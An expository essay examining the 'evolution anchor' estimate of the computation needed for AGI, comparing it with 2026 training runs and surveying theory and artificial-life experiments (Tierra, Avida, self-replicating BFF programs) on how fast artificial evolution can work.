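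But both figures are for a single world, and Cotra's population is $10^{21}$ worms. If they all shared one copy of Minecraft, the computer could perform one operation on each worm's surroundings about every sixty years. If every worm had its own copy, the worlds would take $5 \times 10^{48}$ FLOP, fifty million times as much as the nervous systems. Simulating the environment adds little to the total only if it takes well under 10,000 FLOPS per worm, which is what the worm itself requires. A blogger called Meandering Moose estimated that simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings would take $10^{60}$ FLOP. That allows one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too few.

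Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection that the simulated world must be realistic. They agree that complete physical accuracy is out of reach, but they doubt that the closest copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A designer could build an environment that rewards abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. A good test could also reveal a candidate's competence in far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a lifetime. They reject giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world. This would remove the need to simulate physics, but evolution would have to run in real time, and important developments might take millions of years.

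The reply is convincing about exact copies of nature, but it doesn't show how little computation an adequate environment could need, because nobody has evolved general intelligence in any artificial environment. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to specify the least detailed world that could produce intelligence and made little progress. They also saw that success would have undermined the exercise, because the evolution anchor is appealing for describing something that happened, while an estimate for a minimal world would describe something that might work.

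In discussing the objection with Sempere, the forecaster Misha Yagudin questioned whether Cotra meant anyone to simulate evolution at all. Her stated assumption is that human-made architectures and training methods will be about as efficient as natural selection, and so will need a similar amount of computation. On that reading, the computation needed to run Minecraft is irrelevant, and what matters is whether the efficiency assumption is true.

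### What an engineer could skip

There are good reasons to think that people could be more efficient. Natural selection was never trying to produce intelligence, and as a method of doing so it is extremely wasteful. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste:

- Intelligence has costs, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, and these often outweigh the benefits even where clever animals do well.
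- In deadly environments, animals tend to die before an ability to learn can pay off.
- Where selection for intelligence is weak, improvements spread slowly, and any later improvements that depend on them have to wait.
- A great deal of selection goes into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Populations get stuck with designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could notice this and search more widely, or set a series of tests that become harder gradually.
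- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations.

Avoiding all this should save many orders of magnitude, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that they have no basis for saying how many. It could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to the two ends of the corrected range, those savings leave very different bills:

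| Saving | Cheapest model of the neuron | Most detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP |
| 5 orders of magnitude | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | $3 \times 10^{46}$ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{41}$ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |

The lowest of these figures can't be right for any method that people have tried. A single modern AI chip performs $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations in about half a minute, and many evolutionary experiments have used more than that. There is little evidence to rule out the other figures. The saving matters more than any other number in the calculation but has the least evidence behind it.

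### The largest training runs of 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a database of notable AI models, which includes estimates, where possible, of the computation used to train them. According to Our World in Data, the highest figure in early December 2026 is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

| Estimate of evolution's computation | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
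|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, lower best guess | $2 \times 10^{37}$ | 20 billion |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, bound from the body's energy use | $1.7 \times 10^{40}$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, bound from the brain's energy use | $6 \times 10^{40}$ | $6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Cotra | $10^{41}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |
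| Erdil | $10^{45}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Errors in the figure for GPT-6 Astra hardly matter here. Epoch AI's least certain estimates could be off by a factor of 31 either way, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, but even an error that large would leave Cotra's anchor at least three trillion times higher. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so a larger run may be missing. However, not all leading models need such large runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

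Evolution's total covers the whole search for a working brain, whereas Epoch AI's figure covers only the final training run and leaves out the earlier models and failed experiments from which developers learned what to train. A fairer comparison might include these, but the total would still fall far short of the anchor. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and each chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ FLOPS. A thousand such data centres running at full capacity for ten years would perform about $5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, 200 million times less than the anchor, and a single one would need two trillion years to reach it.

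Since 2020, the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and another twenty years of this growth would bring it to $10^{41}$. The growth is very unlikely to last that long, because training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, and twenty more years of that would multiply them by more than 70 billion. If spending stayed level and chips kept improving at the recent rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, reaching $10^{41}$ would take about 80 years.

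### Why AI needed so much less

By Cotra's figures, the worms perform as much computation in 94 seconds as was used to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company says the model likely marks the beginning of AGI. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is less demanding than matching them in nearly all cognitive tasks. Even so, developers could not have built such a model if they had needed anything like evolution's computation.

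The main reason is that Cotra's other guesses were closer to the truth. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of her forecast written in 2026, finds that the most plausible of her anchors started from the computing power of one human brain and assumed that AI would have to learn tasks lasting hours or days. That anchor lay near the middle of her range, and using it alone barely changes her results. (The review gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$ FLOP, which is Erdil's figure and not hers.)

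Cotra's forecast was still about twenty years too late, and the review attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. She had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of her model and relied mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. At the frontier of AI, efficiency tripled each year. Combined with growth in hardware and spending, this increased effective computation by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. When another forecaster put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

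Better algorithms explain why AI arrived early, but they account for only a small part of the distance to the evolution anchor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, it rose by a factor of about 700. GPT-6 Astra's training would then be equivalent to about $7 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and $10^{41}$ is still more than 100 billion times larger. Most of the gap comes from the anchor's original assumption that human methods would be no more efficient than natural selection. Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than natural selection does, because selection depends only on which animals had offspring. Language models also learn from text by people whose brains had already evolved, so their training can skip part of the work evolution did. An experimenter who evolved minds from nothing would have neither advantage, so the success of trained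 models is no evidence that artificial evolution would take little computation.

### Neither an upper bound nor a forecast

The figure of $10^{41}$ FLOP, often treated as an upper bound on the computation needed for AGI on the grounds that evolution needed no more, now looks far too high for AI in general. As a bound for artificial evolution, it could be far too low. Simulating the environment may take more computation than simulating the brains, and neurons may perform more than 33 operations a second. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck, and Erdil would add up to six orders of magnitude to account for this.

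A less obvious problem is that natural evolution may have had a better way of searching than an artificial version would. The computer scientist Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that some of the progress relevant to AI came before there were any neurons, when evolution arrived at a way of organising genomes that made later improvements easier to find. The estimates based on neurons all leave out that work. Lin makes a related point about brains, whose wiring is more complicated than that of the artificial networks of 2020 and changes during life. She doubts that anyone knows how to specify the range of designs that evolution explored. If an experimenter chose a form of genome that could not express a suitable design, or could express one but offered no path to it, the search would fail even with $10^{41}$ FLOP.

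The figure is also a poor forecast. It gives a date only when combined with assumptions about hardware and spending, and that date would be when developers could afford a method they no longer need. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn suggested cutting the figure's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than the alternatives. A total in FLOP also doesn't determine how long artificial evolution would take, because extra processors can evaluate more candidates at once but each generation still has to wait for the one before.

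## How fast selection can work, in theory

The claim that artificial evolution is faster than natural evolution conflates three quantities: how many generations pass in a second, how much information selection adds in each generation, and how long it takes to evaluate one candidate. A computer can run far more generations per second than nature does and still make slow progress, because selection adds little information in each generation or because a useful evaluation takes a long time.

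### Generation times

A human generation takes about 25 years, but bacteria can go through several in a day. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, researchers move a hundredth of each culture of *E. coli* to fresh food every day. The bacteria double between six and seven times to return to their earlier numbers, so they go through about 2,400 generations a year. They have passed 75,000 generations, which would take people almost two million years.

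If each digital candidate has its own processor, a generation takes about as long as one evaluation. The last column below shows how long it would take to run 240,000 generations, roughly the number that separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

| Candidate | Time per generation | Generations per year | Time for 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 years | 0.04 | 6 million years |
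| Simulated 20-year childhood, at 1,000 times real speed | 7.3 days | 50 | 4,800 years |
| Lenski's bacteria | 3.6 hours | 2,400 | 100 years |
| Program with a one-hour evaluation | 1 hour | 8,800 | 27 years |
| Program with a one-millisecond evaluation | 1 millisecond | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | 4 minutes |

The simulated children evolve over a thousand times faster than people but about fifty times slower than the bacteria. These figures also assume unlimited hardware. With 10,000 candidates and only 100 processors, each generation takes a hundred times as long. Having more processors than candidates helps only if a single evaluation can be split across several processors.

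### Why testing intelligence takes so long

A test of general intelligence has to cover many kinds of task and detect small improvements. Suppose one candidate passes 50% of tasks and its mutated offspring passes 51%. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, an experimenter needs to give each about 20,000 tasks. At a minute per task, that would take each candidate two weeks if it did them one at a time. But if the candidates are digital, the experimenter can make 20,000 copies of each and run all the tasks at once.

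Making more copies of a candidate doesn't shorten the learning it needs before it can be tested. If each day's learning depends on the previous day's, a thousand copies that each learn for a week can't replace one that learns for twenty years. An experimenter could avoid the wait by evolving candidates that are competent from the start, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar things, and a test can't measure that ability without giving candidates time to learn.

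Short tests can help in two ways. An experimenter could give 1,000 candidates a one-hour test and raise only the best ten to adulthood. This avoids 99% of the childhoods, but a generation still takes a week. Alternatively, the experimenter could select on the one-hour test alone for 1,000 generations and then check the result with a full upbringing. That would allow about 7,500 generations a year instead of 50. However, selection would favour whatever passes the short test, and the experimenter could check only about seven times a year whether the test was a bad proxy. A candidate might do well after an hour because it had inherited the answers, without being able to learn well over twenty years.

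### One bit per generation

The number of generations matters less if each can achieve more. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves a set of equally likely possibilities.

In the simplest case, a breeder keeps the better half of a very large population in every generation and lets each survivor leave two identical copies. Suppose that success depends on having the right values at $k$ particular sites in the genome, each of which can be 0 or 1. If the genomes start out random, a share $2^{-k}$ of the population has all $k$ values right. That share can at most double in each generation, so after $t$ generations it is at most

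$$2^{t} \times 2^{-k}$$

It can't reach 1 until $t = k$. Specifying $k$ bits therefore takes at least $k$ generations, which limits selection to one bit per generation. Harsher selection raises the limit. If only one in eight offspring survives, as when two parents have sixteen offspring and two live, the limit is three bits per generation.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Kimura estimated how fast living things accumulate genetic information through selection. He showed that the rate is proportional to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. If a gene variant starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,024, its spread to the whole population adds $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits and produces a total load of $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.9$. At 0.199 per generation, which Kimura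 took as a typical load, the replacement takes about 35 generations and adds 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals had accumulated about $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. That is only about 12 megabytes, though the estimate implicitly assumes roughly one generation a year.

### What recombination adds

The physicist David MacKay found that the limit of about one bit per generation applies to populations that rely on mutation alone. With recombination, such as crossover, a population can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits.

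The ones-counting problem shows why. In a large population of random strings with $G = 10{,}000$, scores average 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2 = 50$. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 points. Selection also reduces the variety in the population, but thorough recombination largely restores it without lowering the average, so the next generation can make a similar gain. The population approaches a perfect score in about $2\sqrt{G} = 200$ generations, which specifies 10,000 bits at an average of 50 per generation. Without recombination, the whole population soon descends from a few good strings and can improve only through new mutations, most of which are harmful once the score is high. At one bit per generation, it would need about 10,000 generations.

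This result relies on the bits being independent. In a working program or brain, however, the value of one part usually depends on the rest, and mixing two good designs can produce a bad one. Evolution can therefore achieve the $\sqrt{G}$ rate on unusually favourable problems, but we should not expect that rate for intelligence.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound, which holds however the sites interact. They measure information by how far selection has shifted the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be by chance alone. The information a population gains in one generation is then at most

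$$k\,N\,C$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $k$ is the number of parents selected for each offspring (one or two), and $C$ is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally the candidates reproduce. If the better half have two offspring each on average and the rest have none, $C$ is one bit.

This bound is $N$ times higher than the early limits, and Hledík and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a single beneficial mutation in a population of 100. Without selection, the mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually spreading to everyone. If only carriers may reproduce, it spreads to everyone in one generation, and the population gains 6.6 bits of information at a selection cost of 6.6 bits. Much weaker selection improves the odds only slightly, but its cost is so low that the population can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is inefficient because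 much of its effect is to make the mutation spread faster, which doesn't change the final outcome. The early limits assumed something close to this strong-selection case.

Selection can therefore produce large gains when it acts weakly on many sites at once. With a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution was this fast, because some selection was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier adaptations.

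### How much an evaluation can buy

In artificial evolution, each generation requires about $N$ evaluations, so dividing the bound by $N$ gives the most information one evaluation can provide, $kC$. This is two bits if half the population survives and every offspring has two parents. A larger population gains more per generation but not per evaluation.

At two bits per evaluation, accumulating Kimura's $10^8$ bits would take a minimum of roughly 50 million evaluations. If each evaluation simulated a twenty-year childhood, the total would be a billion years of simulated life. Even with brains as large as ours, this would take much less computation than the evolution anchor implies, so limits on information don't by themselves rule out a fast route to intelligence. But real searches would probably need far more evaluations, and Kimura's total was a rough figure for the improved organisation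 of all higher animals, not an estimate of what intelligence requires.

Hledík and colleagues note that, beyond some point, stronger selection improves the next generation but reduces later improvement, because it destroys variety, as the loss of string A did in the ten-bit example. An experimenter therefore can't always get more from each evaluation by selecting more harshly.

Living populations also have to maintain the information they have gained, because mutations constantly damage it. The forum post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for tight limits on both how fast a population can gain information and how much it can maintain, but a simulation described in its addendum did not match those limits. In a second version of the simulation, the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would in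 principle allow the entire human genome to be meaningful. Hledík and colleagues derive the same relationship for sexual populations in which mutations are plentiful and selection is weak.

They also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Weak selection maintained 88 bits, although each site had only about a 67% chance of carrying the better version. Spreading information thinly over many sites may be important in animals with long genomes. This is less necessary in artificial evolution, because a computer can save its best candidate and copy it without errors.

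### Which functions can evolve

Counting bits doesn't show whether selection can find the right ones. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which functions can evolve with feasible resources.

In his model, an organism receives $n$ yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no response. The ideal function gives the best response to each combination of inputs. The organism gains a point each time it gives the best response and loses a point each time it doesn't, and its performance is its average score over its experiences. Each generation produces a limited number of mutations, and each mutation is tested on a limited sample of experiences. If any are clearly better than the current version, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that is about as good does. Selection depends only on overall performance, not on which experiences went badly.

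Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only polynomially with $n$ and the required accuracy. Polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. With 100 inputs, $n^2$ is 10,000, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

One evolvable class consists of rules such as "respond if inputs 1 and 4 are both on", provided that all combinations of inputs are equally common. If a rule of moderate length lacks a condition it needs, adding that condition improves performance. Once it has all the conditions it needs, removing an unnecessary one also improves performance. There is always a small change that improves the rule, and the number of generations required grows only slightly faster than $n$.

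The number of experiences in Valiant's proof is much less encouraging, growing as $(n/\varepsilon)^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 inputs and an error of 0.01, evolution would need about a thousand generations, but testing each mutation would require about $10^{24}$ experiences. At one millisecond per experience, a single processor would take 30 trillion years per test. A real run would probably need far fewer experiences, since the proof has to cover the worst case, but the example shows that a problem solvable in few generations can still require an impractical number of evaluations.

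Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function answers "yes" if an odd number of the inputs in some hidden set are on. Suppose the hidden set is inputs 1 and 3, and a candidate uses 1, 3 and 4. The candidate is right whenever input 4 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so it is right half the time and its average score is exactly zero. Every other wrong set also scores zero, however close it is to the right one, so evolution can do no better than guess among the $2^n$ possible sets of $n$ inputs. A learner that can examine individual examples can solve parity easily, because each example gives an equation about the hidden set, and a little over $n$ of them are usually enough to solve for it. The difficulty comes entirely from reducing many examples to a single score. Learning methods that use only averages over many examples have the same difficulty, so parity does not by itself show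 that evolution is worse than they are.

Some failures depend on the starting point. If rules can also require inputs to be off, a rule with many conditions will almost always answer "no". When "no" is usually the best answer, such a rule scores well despite being useless, and small changes may not improve it. An experimenter can solve this problem by starting every run from a rule with no conditions, but a living population can't go back to the beginning without a disastrous loss of fitness.

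### Building up in stages

Valiant's limits apply to one stage of evolution towards one target. He suggests that complex organisms evolved in stages, in which circuits that evolved for one purpose became inputs for the next. There is no limit to the complexity this can produce, so long as each stage is beneficial on its own and its target can be reached from what already exists. He calls the process "evolvable target pursuit".

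This is the best theoretical support for testing candidates in stages, and parity shows how much this method can help and what it requires. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of a hidden set of 50 inputs out of 100. Instead of rewarding only the complete answer, the experimenter first rewards the parity of one member of the set, then of two, and so on. Each stage adds one input, which takes at most 100 attempts to find, so the whole search takes at most 5,000 attempts instead of about $10^{30}$. But the experimenter must already know the hidden set to design these stages.

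Nobody knows what the stages should be for general intelligence. Animal evolution offers one sequence that worked, but it is unclear which parts of it were necessary. The stages can, however, change gradually. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010) proved that any evolutionary algorithm of Valiant's kind can be converted into one that tracks a changing target, provided the target changes slowly enough. An experimenter could therefore make some tests gradually harder without losing earlier progress.

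### Random, cumulative and designed search

In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010) compared evolution directly with design. He modelled an organism as a single computer program whose fitness is the whole number it produces. A mutated program replaces the current one if it produces a larger number. The goal is to match the largest number that any program of up to $N$ bits can produce. As $N$ increases, that number grows faster than any formula a computer could follow, so no fixed procedure can keep reaching it.

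| Search | Mutations needed | For $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random, starting afresh each time | about $2^N$ | $10^{301}$ |
| Random, keeping improvements | roughly $N^2$ | 1 million |
| Chosen by a designer, in the right order | about $N$ | 1,000 |

In the proof, the organism contains an estimate of a particular number between 0 and 1, and the estimate is always too low. The more of the estimate's binary digits are correct, the larger the number the organism can produce. The first useful mutation adds a half to the estimate, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the result is too high, the program runs forever and the mutation fails. A designer who tries these mutations in order therefore gets one more correct digit from each attempt. When mutations occur at random, the $k$th useful one turns up about once in $k$ attempts, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Waiting for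 the first $N$ in order therefore takes about $1 + 2 + \dots + N$ attempts, or roughly $N^2/2$.

In this model, blind evolution is only moderately slower than design, which would be encouraging for evolving intelligence, but the result depends on very strong assumptions. A mutation can be any program that rewrites the organism. Shorter programs are more likely to occur, and the useful mutations happen to be short, so they occur often. The model also relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no real computer can do in general. The oracle supplies the information that the organism accumulates, as the fitness function does in ones-counting.

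Chaitin acknowledges that using the oracle to screen out mutations that never finish is questionable, and that he hasn't proved random evolution must be slower than design. For a related task, naming very large infinite numbers, he suspects that evolution may not accumulate improvements at all.

Abrahão later removed some of the idealisation by proving a similar result for programs with limited running time, according to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021). The paper also reports experiments in which mutations generated in Chaitin's way produced faster adaptation than uniformly random changes. The lesson that carries over best to practical work is that the speed of adaptation depends heavily on how mutations are generated. Chaitin's earlier model, which changed individual bits at random, took exponential time to reach its goal.

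### What the models leave out

None of these models includes learning during a lifetime, which affects both how much information evolution has to find and how long it takes to find it. A genome can specify a learner that gets the rest of what an intelligent adult knows from experience, so evolution may have to find relatively few bits. But the more a candidate has to learn for itself, the longer it takes to evaluate, which moves the experiment towards the slow end of the table of generation times.

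The bound of Hledík and colleagues applies to information about whatever selection favours, so a population can gain bits by adapting to a quirk in a badly designed test as readily as by becoming more intelligent. Valiant's model avoids this problem by assuming an ideal function, but nobody can write down that function for general intelligence.

Valiant's and Chaitin's models also leave out ecology. Success in them depends on an outside standard in which other organisms play no part, whereas Barricelli's numbers depended on one another to reproduce, so the conditions for success changed as the population did. The two models are therefore a poor guide to open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution such as convergence rate* (2017) reports that Chaitin's model meets one formal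 definition of open-ended evolution, but that no system with computable dynamics can. That would exclude any ordinary computer program. But the definition concerns unlimited time, so a program that fails to meet it could still produce new forms for longer than anyone could watch.

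## Experiments with self-copying programs

Programs that copy themselves don't need to be scored. Those that make more copies become more common, and how many copies a program makes depends partly on which other programs are nearby. Experiments with such programs therefore include the ecology that Valiant's and Chaitin's models leave out.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built a world of self-copying programs called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by a fixed fitness function can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms aren't free to find their own ways of succeeding.

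Ray wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions, and all it did was find its beginning and end, reserve a block of memory of the same size, and copy itself there. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and the programs took turns using the processor. A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run any other program's code. When space ran short, a routine called the reaper removed programs, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. Mutations flipped random bits, mostly during copying. Ray's laptop ran about 12 million instructions an hour, enough for some 15,000 births, or roughly forty generations.

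Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using its exact address. He ran it only on a simulated computer, partly because code that evolved on real machines might spread as a virus and be hard to eradicate.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind arose when a single mutation turned the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the pattern marking the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine, which could reproduce only by running a neighbour's. These parasites had less to copy, so they outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. The two populations then rose and fell in cycles.

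Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Other programs became hyper-parasites, which took over the processor of any parasite that ran their copying routine and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform population that followed, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and cheats then inserted themselves between the cooperators. Ray had not programmed any of these relationships.

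Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray turned mutation off and started a population with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions. A fitness function that tested each program alone would have eliminated the parasite at once, since it can't copy itself without a host.

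The programs also became more efficient. *Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995) reports that the shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. After a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, which reduced the time it spent checking whether it had finished. Programmers call this unrolling the loop (Ray, *An Intricate Adaptation*, 1995). The same program also got double its share of processing time.

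But these are better ways of doing what the first program could already do. Runs got stuck at different program lengths, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued. In Tierra, a program gained nothing from doing arithmetic or storing information unless this helped it copy itself. Ray thought that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity, since similar instruction sets can express any computation, but being able to express a complex program is not enough if complexity brings no advantage.

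### Avida's nine logic functions

Avida, a later system, gives programs tasks besides copying themselves. Richard Lenski, who ran the long experiment on bacteria, and three colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). They started each population with 3,600 identical programs on a grid. Each of these programs had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 had no function but could mutate into something useful. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour.

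Programs could also read strings of 32 bits and output an answer. A program that correctly computed one of nine logic functions received more processing time and so reproduced faster. Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, performed a logic operation. It gives 0 in each bit position where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Programs had to build the other functions by combining *nand* operations.

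| Functions | *Nand* operations needed | Processing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, the hardest of the nine functions, outputs 1 at each bit where the two inputs agree and 0 where they differ. A program got no reward for a function if even one of the 32 output bits was wrong. The rewards were multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as much processing time as one of the same length that performed none.

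Each population evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's generation time. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. The 360 populations covered every way of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved in at least one population in every group of ten. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular one was essential.

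Because the computer recorded every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could trace how one population acquired EQU. The ability appeared at the 111th mutational step, in a program with 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genome, but the programs that eventually dominated the population descended from them. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program lost the ability. Discarding every harmful mutation would therefore have prevented EQU from evolving by this route.

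These results strongly support the view that complex abilities evolve in steps, by reusing parts of simpler ones. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful, and reply that evolutionary theory requires this. That is convincing for biology, where useful intermediate stages arise naturally, but in artificial evolution somebody has to supply them. The experimenters chose functions that programs could build from one another, and doubled the reward for each additional *nand* operation. Nobody knows the equivalent list for general intelligence. Such a list also sets a limit, because a program that performed all nine functions could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

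### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a program that someone wrote, but the experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. The strings were run as programs in BFF, a language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as one program and separated the strings again. A running program could overwrite any part of the joined string, including its own instructions.

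In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One such program consists of eight instructions followed by the same eight in reverse, so a backwards copy also works. Ashford and colleagues note that these experiments closely resemble Barricelli's.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Replicators took over about as often without random mutation. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 short runs, which suggested that they were seldom present from the start.

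A follow-up by the same Google team undermines that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect only takeovers, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises individual replicators, by running each program repeatedly beside random strings. They then compared how many programs different methods go through before the first replicator appears:

| Method | Programs tested, on average |
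|---|---|
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the length of a string, so a program can use it to start copying in the right place. With this adjustment, random sampling finds a replicator about 53 times faster than interaction does. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which matches a count of interactions rather than programs, since each interaction produces two programs to test.) A replicator still needs interaction to spread. But adjusted random sampling is the fastest method because the people who adjusted it knew what a replicator needs.

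The first replicators are weak evidence of evolution's creative power, because they are short enough to find by luck. Length may also explain why none appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. When they put a handwritten replicator into the soup, its copies often took over. A mind can't arise by luck in this way, so it would have to develop after replication starts. In some of the 2024 runs, later replicators displaced earlier ones, but the improvement was again in copying.

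### Why novelty runs out

Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first but eventually "peter out", according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002). Packard and colleagues wrote in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) that no artificial-life model came close to the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

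Researchers disagree on what would count as success. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) requires a system to keep producing objects of increasing complexity, while looser definitions require only that new forms keep appearing. Some measures track how long components of the population, such as particular genes, persist. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so.

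Other measures use data compression, because simple patterns compress well. Random noise hardly compresses at all, so it scores as highly complex on a crude version of this measure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues corrected for this with a measure that gives noise a score near zero. However, a soup full of copies of one string can score highly, so the measure detects a takeover but doesn't show that anything new is still appearing.

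Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the fitness function from an evolving population and measured three things:

- *Activity* is the share of genetic changes that persist for more than 500 generations.
- *Complexity* is how poorly a description of the phenotypes compresses.
- *Diversity* is how widely the phenotypes are spread out.

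A run counted as active if at least a tenth of the changes persisted, and as open-ended only if complexity kept rising. Seven of the 12 runs, each lasting 10,000 generations, stayed active. None was open-ended, because complexity levelled off at similar values in all seven.

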